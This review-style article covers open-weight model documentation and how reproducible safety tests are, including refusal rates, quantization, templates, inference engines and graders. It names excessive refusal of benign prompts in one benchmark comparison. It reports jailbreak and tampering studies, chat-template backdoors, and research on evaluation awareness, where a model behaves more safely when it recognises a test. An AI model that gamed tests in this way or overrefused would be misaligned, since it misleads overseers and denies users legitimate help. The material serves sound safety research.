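# Model Cards and Technical Reports of Open-Weight AI Models as a Basis for Reproducible Safety Research

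## What is published with an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training. In a language model, they determine the probability of each possible next word given the text so far. Developers usually publish the weights with the small files that software needs to run them, a licence, a model card and often a technical report. A model card is a short structured document that describes a model's intended use, performance, limitations and risks. A technical report is a longer paper on how the developer built, trained and evaluated the model. Developers commonly distribute these materials through Hugging Face, a company whose website, the Hub, hosts models and datasets.

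Safety researchers need the accompanying files and documents as well as the weights. To check whether a model declines dangerous requests as often as its developer claims, a researcher has to run the same weights in the same way the developer did, and she relies on those files and documents to learn how.

### Open-weight, closed and fully open models

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, require an open-weight model to come with its complete weights, a full description of its architecture, its tokenizer, and enough code to run the model on any input and read the probabilities it computes. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A closed model takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Their example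 is ChatGPT in a browser.

A fully open model is one whose developer also releases the training data, the training code and usually intermediate checkpoints. (A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, identified by a version label or file hash.) *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that most developers of open models do not release all of this. Published data also needs its own documentation. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposed standard for complete releases, includes a data card, which should describe what a dataset contains, why and how its makers collected it, and how they prepared it. An open-weight release need not include such documentation.

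### The files in a release

One example is OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, a language model released in August 2025. By October, its repository on the Hub held 196 GB and had 17 commits (recorded changes).

The weights make up nearly all of the release's size. They are stored in fifteen files of a little over 4 GB each, with a small index that maps each block of numbers to its file. The files total about 65.3 GB, which agrees with the 60.8 GiB that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives for the checkpoint, so a researcher can at least confirm that her copy is complete. They are in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends over Python's older pickle format because it is safer and faster. A separate folder holds a second set of weights in seven larger files, with its own configuration, so anyone who reports a result should note which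 set she loaded.

The configuration file, `config.json`, is two kilobytes of text. The loading software reads the model's architecture from it, and a researcher who wants to examine the model's internal workings also starts with this file. A 177-byte file, `generation_config.json`, sets defaults for producing text, including the tokens at which the model stops. A later commit changed it so that generation also stops at the token that marks a call to an outside tool. People who downloaded the model before and after that commit have identical weights but could see different behaviour in any test that involves tools.

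The tokenizer has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and comes in several files, the largest of which is 28 MB. The release also includes a chat template, which converts a conversation into the exact token sequence the model was trained to read. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own format, called harmony. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and labels identify its author as system, developer, user, assistant or tool, in descending order of authority when instructions conflict. "Channels" separate the model's reasoning from the answer meant for the user. In multi-turn conversations, the software should remove the reasoning from earlier turns before the model reads the history.

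The template also determines where the system prompt goes. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the user's first message, and it can change how a model behaves. In gpt-oss it also sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI explains in the repository's `README.md` that the chat template in Transformers, a widely used software library, applies the harmony format automatically, while users who call the model directly have to apply it themselves. Even the official template may be unreliable. One user reported differences between the shipped template and the specification that OpenAI had published elsewhere, in a post on the repository's discussion page titled *Errors in chat template compared to spec*. Such differences matter to safety researchers because a test with the wrong template shows how the model behaves on input that its developer did not train it to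 read.

The licence determines whether researchers may modify the weights and share the modified copy so that others can check their work. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, and added a 201-byte usage policy. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI used the similarly permissive MIT License for its 2026 model GLM-5.2. Both licences let safety researchers modify and share the weights freely.

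### Model card, technical report, system card

Two documents in the gpt-oss release are called "model card". The one on the Hub is the `README.md` file, which is 7 kB long and explains what the model can do and how to start it. It also states that OpenAI ran all its evaluations on the quantized weights (weights stored at reduced precision to save memory), which is useful to know when repeating the tests. The other is a PDF of more than thirty pages that OpenAI titles a model card, though its length and content make it a technical report.

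The PDF gives much more detail about the model's construction. The model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token, and its training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. OpenAI says little about the training data. It describes "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and says it reused a filter from an earlier model to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Researchers cannot tell from this description what the filter removed.

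The report also covers safety tests, including a tampering evaluation, which tests what a model will do after someone has altered its weights, for example by further training. OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, and did not release those versions.

OpenAI says it calls the gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card, its term for the corresponding document on a hosted product, because the models will run inside many systems built by other people, who will make their own decisions about safeguards. A hosted product combines a model with whatever the company has put around it, which may include a hidden system prompt, filters on input and output, and web search. This difference affects how safety figures should be read. If a product blocks nearly all requests for malware in the tests described in its system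 card, that result may depend on a filter outside the model, which a person who downloads a model's weights does not get.

### How the model card took its present form

The model card is older than ChatGPT. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one or two pages to go with any released model. Their concern was uneven error. Commercial face recognition had failed more often on darker-skinned women, and nobody outside the companies knew until the systems were in use. They suggested nine sections:

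- model details, such as developer, date, version and licence
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors that may affect performance, such as demographic group, camera or lighting
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results broken down by the chosen factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Much of this proposal would help a researcher check a claim. Mitchell and colleagues asked for evaluation datasets that third parties can use, for error bars, and for a new card with each new version of a model. Their example was a toxic-comment classifier whose first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and whose fifth version did much better. But they noted that training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and allowed developers to give a bare outline in that case.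 They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, so they wanted outside audits alongside it.

The model card format was also meant for narrower models. One of its two original worked examples detects smiles in photographs, a task with a right answer and a short list of possible errors. The nine sections have no place for a chat template or a system prompt, because such a classifier has neither. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who document generative models and found that the format fits general-purpose language models badly. The developers were unsure which properties of a model they could measure, and who should document the risks once others have modified it.

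Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, and the company turned the proposal into a file format. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a card as a plain text file named `README.md`, with a metadata header in YAML, a notation that both people and programs can read. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives the example of a French language model whose header lists only the language, licence and training dataset. The Hub uses these entries to sort the model into its search categories. Other fields can hold evaluation results or point to a newer version.

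The `base_model` field records part of a model's heritage, meaning the earlier models that served as its base, its teacher or the source of its training data. The Hub supports four relations to a base model: fine-tune (a model trained further from the base), adapter (a small add-on to the base), quantized copy and merge. None of them covers a teacher whose answers the new model was trained to imitate, which is a serious omission for anyone tracing the origins of a model's refusal behaviour.

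The author writes the text below the header freely or fills in a template. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* labels "Societal Impact Assessment", the section for results of tests on child safety, violence and sexual imagery, as optional, but does not give "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" that label. Chae and colleagues write that sections on bias, risks and limitations nevertheless "remain optional" even where the standard templates include them, and that authors often give little detail in them. Difficulty may be a reason as well as reluctance, since participants in Hugging Face's user studies named this section the hardest to write. The Model Openness Framework likewise says that a model card "must" carry an open licence but only "should" cover risks and mitigations.

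### Reproduction and replication

Suppose a developer states in a model card that its model declines 95% of harmful requests. The developer tested the model on 200 harmful requests, and it declined 190. The share of harmful test requests that a model declines is its refusal rate. The developer measured this rate with an evaluation harness, which is software that feeds test items to a model, collects its answers and scores them.

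Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again from the same weights, test and settings. The researcher loads the same checkpoint, puts the same 200 requests to it with the same system prompt and chat template, scores the answers by the same rule, and sees whether about 190 refusals come back. Replication means testing the same claim with different prompts, models or methods. She might write 200 fresh requests, translate the old ones into Swahili, or have people judge the answers in place of software. (Not everyone keeps the words apart. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on a withdrawn model can no longer be "replicated", where the stricter word would be "reproduced".)

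A claim can pass one test and fail the other. If the original requests again yield 190 refusals but the fresh ones yield only 120, the developer reported its result correctly, but the result does not extend much beyond its own test set. If the fresh requests also yield 190 but the original ones yield 150, the general claim looks sound, and the error is in either the developer's report of the test or the researcher's copy of it. She can only tell which if the developer disclosed the settings. If the system prompt is missing, for instance, a failed reproduction proves very little, because the developer can reply that she used the wrong one. Replication requires less disclosure, but she still has to know which requests the developer counted as harmful and which responses it counted as refusals.

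### Why downloadable weights help

Results from a hosted model may be impossible to reproduce, however good its documentation is. Companies update hosted models, sometimes without announcement, and retire old versions. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can rerun the test on them. A downloaded checkpoint doesn't change, so a researcher with enough computing power can send it the same requests years later, even if the developer has moved on to other models or shut down.

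A researcher with the weights can test the model without a product's filters and hidden prompts, so she can attribute what she sees to the model itself. She can also read the probability of every possible next token and trace which internal components produced a refusal, whereas a closed model gives her only text. Michaelov and colleagues judge open weights sufficient for evaluating and comparing models, but only sometimes sufficient for research into internal mechanisms, which may also require the training data or code.

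OpenAI considers the same permanence a danger, because once people have downloaded a model, the company cannot revoke their access or add safeguards to their copies. Researchers cannot fully rely on this permanence either, since a developer can replace or remove the files in a repository, and results also vary with hardware and software versions. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded a model, report the hardware and software they ran it on, and keep a copy. The gpt-oss-120b repository has 17 commits, so the model's name is not enough to identify what a researcher tested. She should also give the commit identifier, which fixes the template and default settings as well.

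## What must be specified to repeat a safety evaluation?

Suppose again that a developer reports 190 refusals out of 200 harmful requests. To get that figure, the developer's software placed each request in the chat template, perhaps after a system prompt, and the tokenizer converted the text into tokens. An inference engine (the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic) then computed a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picked one token, the engine appended it to the text, and these steps repeated until the model produced a stop token or reached a length limit. A grader, which may be a person, a list of phrases typical of refusals or a second language model, then labelled the reply as a refusal or not. The harness coordinated these steps and counted the refusals.

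A different choice at any step could change the count. The released files determine some of these choices, but a researcher can learn the others only if the developer wrote them down.

| Setting | Do the released files settle it? |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Yes, if the researcher knows the commit |
| Numerical precision | For the developer's own weights, but not for copies that others have compressed |
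| Tokenizer | Yes |
| Chat template | Yes, unless the developer tested with a different one |
| System prompt | Only the default, if there is one |
| Sampling settings | Only the defaults |
| Reasoning effort | Only the default |
| Tools | No |
| Harness and inference engine | No |
| Test items | No |
| Grader | No |

A model's default settings may differ from those the developer used in its safety tests. For example, a developer may test a model with a system prompt but release it without one. A researcher therefore depends on the model card or technical report for the system prompt and other test settings. The programmer Simon Willison complained in August 2025 that open-weight models tend to arrive as "an opaque set of model weights plus loose instructions" for a single platform, and that most developers leave quantization to other people.

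### Checkpoint and precision

The number of bits per weight does not fully describe a model's precision, just as the model's name does not identify the checkpoint. Quantization replaces each weight with a nearby value from a short list. A 4-bit copy uses a list of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original. People who run chat models on laptops and phones mostly use such copies, often made by third parties.

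*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized copies of six small models with less compressed versions of the same models. Eleven used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In seven of those eleven, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while the usual measures of text quality held steady or improved. By contrast, Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format used with the llama.cpp engine, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in every model.

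Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that safety behaviour shifted in both directions among three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's safety training), against 45.0% for the original. But when Kaya supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued it more often than the original did. Unlike Kaya's copy of Llama 3.2 3B, Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies became less safe, with refusals falling by over 20 points. The two studies used different prompts and quantization software, so their results need not conflict. But a researcher can't tell from the description "Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit" whether to expect more refusals or fewer.

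In Kaya's tests of the cause, random errors of the same size as the rounding errors had an average effect close to zero, while reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the shift in behaviour. The shift therefore came from the particular errors that one program made in one model. Kaya's Q4_K_M copies showed no shift, which agrees with Kadadekar. Neither study covers a model above 7 billion parameters, and larger models may react differently. Still, anyone who tests a quantized copy should name the exact file and the software that produced it.

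Precision is also set when the model is run. The engine keeps intermediate results for the earlier text in a cache, which users can compress to save memory. The weights file does not record this setting. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives refusal rates for six models on 320 harmful prompts. With a cache of 8 or 4 bits, each model's rate stayed within 4.5 percentage points of its original value. In Mistral 7B, however, a fifth of the original refusals turned into compliance at 4 bits, and new refusals on other prompts offset most of that loss. At 2 bits the rate fell in all six models, and in Gemma 2 9B it fell from 72.8% to 13.4%.

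### Tokenizer, template and system prompt

The tokenizer comes with the weights, but an inference engine may add tokens of its own. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, prepared every prompt themselves and set Ollama, a popular engine, to pass it through unchanged. Ollama still added a token that marks the beginning of a text. When they removed it, Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 8.3 points.

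A chat template can change the prompt without any action by the user. Llama's template includes a date, which Kaya had to hold constant so that runs would be comparable. A template can also carry safety instructions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that combining a safety-oriented template with a safety-oriented system prompt raised the refusal rate for malicious prompts by 12.5% on average, while the models still refused none of the harmless prompts. If a developer used such a system prompt in its tests but did not publish it, other people could not reproduce the reported refusal rate.

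### Sampling, reasoning effort and tools

At temperature 0 the engine always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model received every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choice). A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

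The temperature affects how many replies a researcher should collect per request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the verdict from many replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one reply per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. If a developer reports a refusal rate without the temperature and the number of replies, researchers have to guess both to repeat the evaluation.

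A researcher who copies the settings a developer disclosed for gpt-oss may still run a different test, because a setting such as reasoning effort may not reach the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, tested gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosting companies. One of them, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the reasoning effort correctly, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high.

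Tools matter most for agents, which are models that act through other software, such as a command line or a web browser. The program that gives an agent its tools and instructions is its scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are capability scores, but a test of whether an agent will carry out a harmful task also needs a scaffold. An agent that can't use its tools properly will fail at the harmful task and may look safer than it is.

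### Harness, engine and hardware

Even a simple test can be run in several ways. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI compared four harnesses that include it and found that their default temperatures were 0, 0.5 or 1, each worded or laid out the prompt differently, and only some used a system message. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged only from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions.

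The choice of inference engine can have larger effects. Pape and colleagues ran five models on five engines and a reference library, using the same weights, prompts and hardware at temperature 0. The GSM8K scores of one model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, differed by up to 16.6 points between engines. In a smaller safety test, the same model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points. Much of the GSM8K gap came from two of Ollama's defaults, the extra token and a penalty on repeated words. A researcher who knows about these defaults can correct both. Smaller differences remained after correction because each engine orders and rounds its arithmetic differently.

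*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly uneven pattern in three models of about a billion parameters. The inference engine vLLM gave practically the same scores as the reference software for two of the models, but its scores for the third differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures. Differences between engines were smaller on tests of social bias than on tests of factual knowledge, which is mildly reassuring for safety research, although the study did not test refusals.

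Researchers often leave the engine out of their papers. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 published without code, only 36% named the engine. These figures cover research papers, not model cards, but a researcher repeating a developer's test needs the same information.

Results can still vary when the software and settings are identical. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the graphics processor and the batch size (the number of requests processed at once). If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Yuan and colleagues measured this variation in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources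 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), using 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that, in their tests at temperature 0 with 16-bit numbers, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit arithmetic largely removes the variation.

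Refusals appear to be much less sensitive to batch size. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent the same prompts to small models in batches of different sizes. The automatic grader found a changed safety label in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a further test, 22 of 55 apparent changes recurred under standard vLLM, and none did under a version whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch size. So a different batch size is unlikely to explain a five-point drop in refusal rate, at least in models like these.

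### Hosted copies of open-weight models

Many researchers lack the hardware to run a large model, so they pay a hosting company, which then chooses most of these settings. Epoch AI considers the choice of host the largest source of variation in test results, especially for open-weight models. According to The Decoder, a news site, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond at some hosts in Epoch AI's test and below 40% at others. Part of that gap arose because Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, but some hosts also returned empty replies or cut replies off at a lower length limit than they advertised. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) shows that hosts also differ in how much input they allow for the same model.

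In a safety test, such faults may make a model look safer. An empty reply contains nothing harmful, so a careless grader will count it as a refusal. A host may also filter requests before they reach the model, as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out. A researcher who doesn't know about the filter will attribute its effect to the weights.

Developers' own scores can be reliable. When Epoch AI ran GPQA itself, its results were close to most developers' published scores. That agreement may not extend to refusal tests, which, unlike GPQA, have no answer key.

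### Test items and grader

The choice of test items can change a refusal rate even when the model stays the same. In Larsen's test, the models' behaviour depended heavily on the subject of the request. Fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label for 89% of the requests about copyrighted material, compared with 22% of those about hacking. Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, at 45.9%, so a developer that left them out would report a higher refusal rate for the same weights. A benchmark's name may not identify which items were used. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties.

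Graders can disagree substantially about which replies are harmful. Kaya labelled a sample of the replies by hand, without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and compared these labels with a language model's. For Qwen2.5 3B, the language model labelled 21% of replies harmful, while the hand labels implied a rate of 38%. Much of the disagreement concerned replies cut off at the 128-token limit. Many of these opened like a refusal but had begun to comply before the cutoff. The language model tended to label a reply harmful only if the text itself contained harmful content, whereas Kaya counted any reply that had clearly begun to provide it.

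Both rules are defensible, but their results differ by 17 points on the same replies. A developer should therefore name the grader and its version, publish its instructions, state the length limit and say how it counted partial answers.

### A reported 95% and a measured 90%

Suppose that a researcher matches every setting she can find and obtains a refusal rate of 90%, where the model card gives 95%. Whether this is a failed reproduction depends first on the number of prompts. If each run used its own prompts, drawn independently from the same large pool, she can compare the rates with this formula:

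z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. The denominator is the standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. With 200 prompts in each run, the standard error is 0.026, so the gap of 0.05 is 1.9 standard errors. If the two set-ups were identical, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With 1,000 prompts in each run, the standard error falls to 0.012 and the gap is 4.3 standard errors. Identical set-ups would produce a gap at least that large about once in 50,000 attempts, so some setting probably differs.

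The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If a test set of 1,000 prompts consists of 100 requests, each worded in ten ways, it provides less information than 1,000 independent prompts would, because a model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the others.

If the researcher has the developer's own prompts, a paired comparison is better. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, and this affects both runs equally, so she can remove it by comparing the labels prompt by prompt. She ignores the prompts on which the runs agree. Let b be the number of prompts that the model refused only in the developer's run, and c the number that it refused only in hers. McNemar's test then uses:

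z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

With 190 refusals against 180, b is always 10 more than c. If b is 12 and c is 2, z is 2.7, and the exact version of the test gives a probability of about 1.3%. The same 200 prompts, which were inconclusive before, now give fairly clear evidence of a real difference. If the labels in the two runs were unrelated, b would be about 19 and c about 9, and z would be only 1.9. The gain therefore comes entirely from the model's tendency to treat the same prompt the same way in both runs.

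Kaya's Llama result shows how much the choice of formula can matter. Of 400 jailbreak prompts, only the original model complied with 54, and only the 4-bit copy complied with 13. The difference between the models is 5.0 standard errors under the paired formula, but would have been 3.0 under the formula for independent prompts. The evidence for a difference is the imbalance between the two counts, not the total number of changed labels. With Kaya's 8-bit copies, between 3% and 10% of prompts changed labels, but the changes in the two directions nearly balanced, so the compliance rates hardly moved.

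To run the paired test, the researcher needs the developer's label for every prompt, which a percentage in a model card does not provide. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing scores for each item for this purpose. The labels would also show her which prompts were labeled differently. If the disagreements are mostly over half-refusals that reached the length limit, she should check the grader before the weights.

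### What the weights settle

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models, as companies now offer them, are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or explains language models. Scientists test a model to learn how it will behave in future. This requires that the model stay the same, that the behaviour they measure come from the model rather than the software around it, and that they can observe whatever their question requires. Closed models fail all three requirements because companies update them without notice, add hidden prompts and filters, and return only text.

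Michaelov and colleagues illustrate what a model's text output conceals with the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something as a substitute. To test whether a model understands the situation, a researcher would compare the probabilities the model assigns to "leaves" and "water", which she can't do if she sees only its first choice. Michaelov and colleagues argue that downloadable weights fix the model's version, separate the model from other software and reveal much of what the text conceals.

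They still accept closed models for existence proofs, since a single transcript of a chatbot giving dangerous instructions shows that it can happen, and for studies of how people use current products. They object more to current practice than to hosted models as such, and they allow that a company could meet many of their objections by keeping fixed versions available and hosting the model without its surrounding software.

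A researcher who has the open weights knows which model she is testing, but she may not know how the developer tested it. She can still make a sound claim of her own about the checkpoint under the settings she reports. She can check the developer's 95% figure only if the developer disclosed enough about the system prompt, the test items and the grader.

Michaelov and colleagues also suggest that researchers without enough computing power use companies that host open-weight models, and say this resolves the versioning problem. This claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's results. A hosted open-weight model has much the same defects as a closed one if the host doesn't disclose its quantization or filters. Pape and colleagues advise researchers who use such a service to record the provider, the date and all parameters, and to treat the results as dependent on that date.

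It is also unknown whether the training data included the test items. Michaelov and colleagues consider this a serious confound. A model may have learned to refuse the exact requests in a public benchmark but still comply when someone rewords them. Other researchers could then reproduce the published refusal rate, but it would overstate how reliably the model refuses such requests.

### Evaluation awareness and the chat template

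Researchers often need open weights to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, because they look for it in the model's internal activity. If a model behaves better when its input resembles a test, its published scores, including refusal rates, will overstate how safely it behaves in use.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examines models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss families. The paper reports a total of 15 models but names only ten in these families. The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, on 203 prompts that suggest either a test or ordinary use. At every layer, they subtracted the average activations for ordinary use from the average for tests and used the resulting direction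 as a probe.

They then took 400 prompts from another dataset and measured how far each prompt's activations pointed in that direction. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random test prompt scores higher than a random prompt from ordinary use. A value of 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing. For each model, they took the layer with the value farthest from 0.5. They found that this distance grew approximately in proportion to a fixed power of the number of parameters (a power law).

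The researchers hope to use this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. That goes well beyond the evidence, since a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. A model may never use that information, and the study did not measure whether it changed any answers. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so choosing the best layer gives more chances of a high score.

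The comparison between families also depends on the developers' chat templates. The researchers limited the study to models trained to follow instructions because these come with a standard template. They checked this choice on gpt-oss-20b with three templates: the default from Hugging Face, an imitation of OpenAI's harmony format, and one written in Jinja2, a templating language. The default gave a substantially stronger signal than the other two. The researchers suggest that OpenAI had optimised the default for the model but did not test this.

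The check covers only one model, but if the template alone can change the signal substantially, some of the differences between families in the main result may come from their templates. Comparisons within a family avoid that problem, but only Gemma has more than two named sizes, and its largest model does not follow the family's pattern.

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters but left them out of the main analysis. The signal in these models did not grow with size as expected, and it was often strongest in different layers than in the other families. The researchers cite reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. That could explain the results, but the researchers kept the largest Gemma model even though its signal peaked about as early, at layer 3 compared with layer 2 in the largest Qwen model. Excluding a family after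 it has failed to fit the trend makes the trend look more general than it is. To check the explanation, another researcher would need to know what was in Qwen's training data, which she cannot determine from the weights.

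## What do developers' documents say about safety?

Developers disclose very different amounts about their safety tests. OpenAI devotes about twenty pages of the gpt-oss model card to safety. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) covers the subject in four paragraphs and three rows of a results table. One critic found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the document DeepSeek released with its V3.2 model.

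Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called its model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. A smaller version followed on 30 July with its own card, *Inkling-Small Model Card* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026).

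The cards from OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab make a useful comparison because the two companies took such different approaches. Both are American, though, so their practice is a poor guide to the whole field. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 942 million downloads of Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, by March 2026, nearly twice the figure for Meta's Llama. "Not stated" in the table means only that the developer left the point out of the card.

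| Question | gpt-oss card | Inkling and Inkling-Small cards |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Forbidden content, jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, false statements, bias, biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Harmful requests, needless refusals, flattery, manipulation, psychological harm, weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control |
| Which checkpoint? | The default models unless noted, plus unreleased fine-tuned versions | Not stated which of two published formats |
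| Reasoning effort? | High for capability benchmarks and fine-tuned versions, not stated for refusal tests | 0.99 for Inkling, not stated for Inkling-Small |
| System prompt? | Default for capability benchmarks, not stated for refusal tests | Not stated |
| External filters? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Test items? | Described, with numbers for some tests but not for refusal tests | Two safety benchmarks named, without numbers of items |
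| Grader? | Language models applying OpenAI's policies, named for one test | Not stated |
| Baseline? | OpenAI's hosted models, other open-weight models, human experts | Eight other models for Inkling, nine for Inkling-Small |
| Uncertainty? | No error bars in the tables | No error bars |
| Outside testers? | Named | Mentioned but not named |
| Unfavourable results? | Yes, with figures | One weakness described, without a rate |

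### Refusals and jailbreaks

OpenAI used two sets of prompts to test how gpt-oss responds to requests that its policies forbid, such as those for hateful content or illicit advice. On the older set, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.967 and 1.000 in all eight categories. OpenAI's recent models do so well on this set that the company no longer learns much from it and plans to stop publishing the results. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, uses longer conversations that resemble real use. On this set, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.967 for sexual content involving minors but only 0.692 for non-violent illicit requests, a category in which it had a perfect score on the older set.

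These figures are `not_unsafe` scores, OpenAI's measure of the share of replies that a grading model does not judge unsafe under OpenAI's policy. A reply can pass because the model refused or because it answered with harmless general information, so a researcher who counts only refusals could get a lower figure from the same replies.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b's resistance to jailbreaks with StrongREJECT, inserting known jailbreaks into prompts from its own refusal tests and labeling the replies with its own policy graders. The model scored between 0.979 and 0.993 in four categories of harm. Thinking Machines Lab reports a StrongREJECT score of 98.6% for Inkling, but the results may not be comparable because OpenAI used its own prompts and graders, and Thinking Machines Lab does not say which prompts or grader it used.

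StrongREJECT also barely separates current models. Thinking Machines Lab lists scores for Inkling and eight other models, and all nine fall between 98.0% and 99.8%. Its model card also lists scores on FORTRESS, a safety test with an adversarial part and a benign part. The card doesn't define either score, but higher adversarial scores appear to mean safer replies, and higher benign scores appear to mean fewer needless refusals. The adversarial scores range from 36.0% to 96.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same StrongREJECT score as Inkling but scored 36.0% on adversarial FORTRESS, compared with 78.0% for Inkling. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the highest StrongREJECT score of the nine but scored 65.6% on adversarial FORTRESS. Reporting StrongREJECT alone could therefore make all nine models look about equally safe.

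The benign scores matter as well, because a model can look very safe on harmful prompts by refusing a great deal. Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, had the highest adversarial score in the table, 96.0%, but scored only 55.1% on the benign part, where Inkling scored 95.9%. A reader can detect excessive refusal only if the developer reports both figures.

Thinking Machines Lab's model cards include safety scores for several competitors' open-weight model families. The lab lists scores on adversarial FORTRESS of 77.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 32.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and its earlier card lists 71.3% for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. It does not say who ran these tests or with what settings. The scores for closed models may also reflect filters outside the model. The large gaps are a good reason to rerun FORTRESS on the open-weight models, but the figures cannot replace the developers'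 own reports.

### Missing settings

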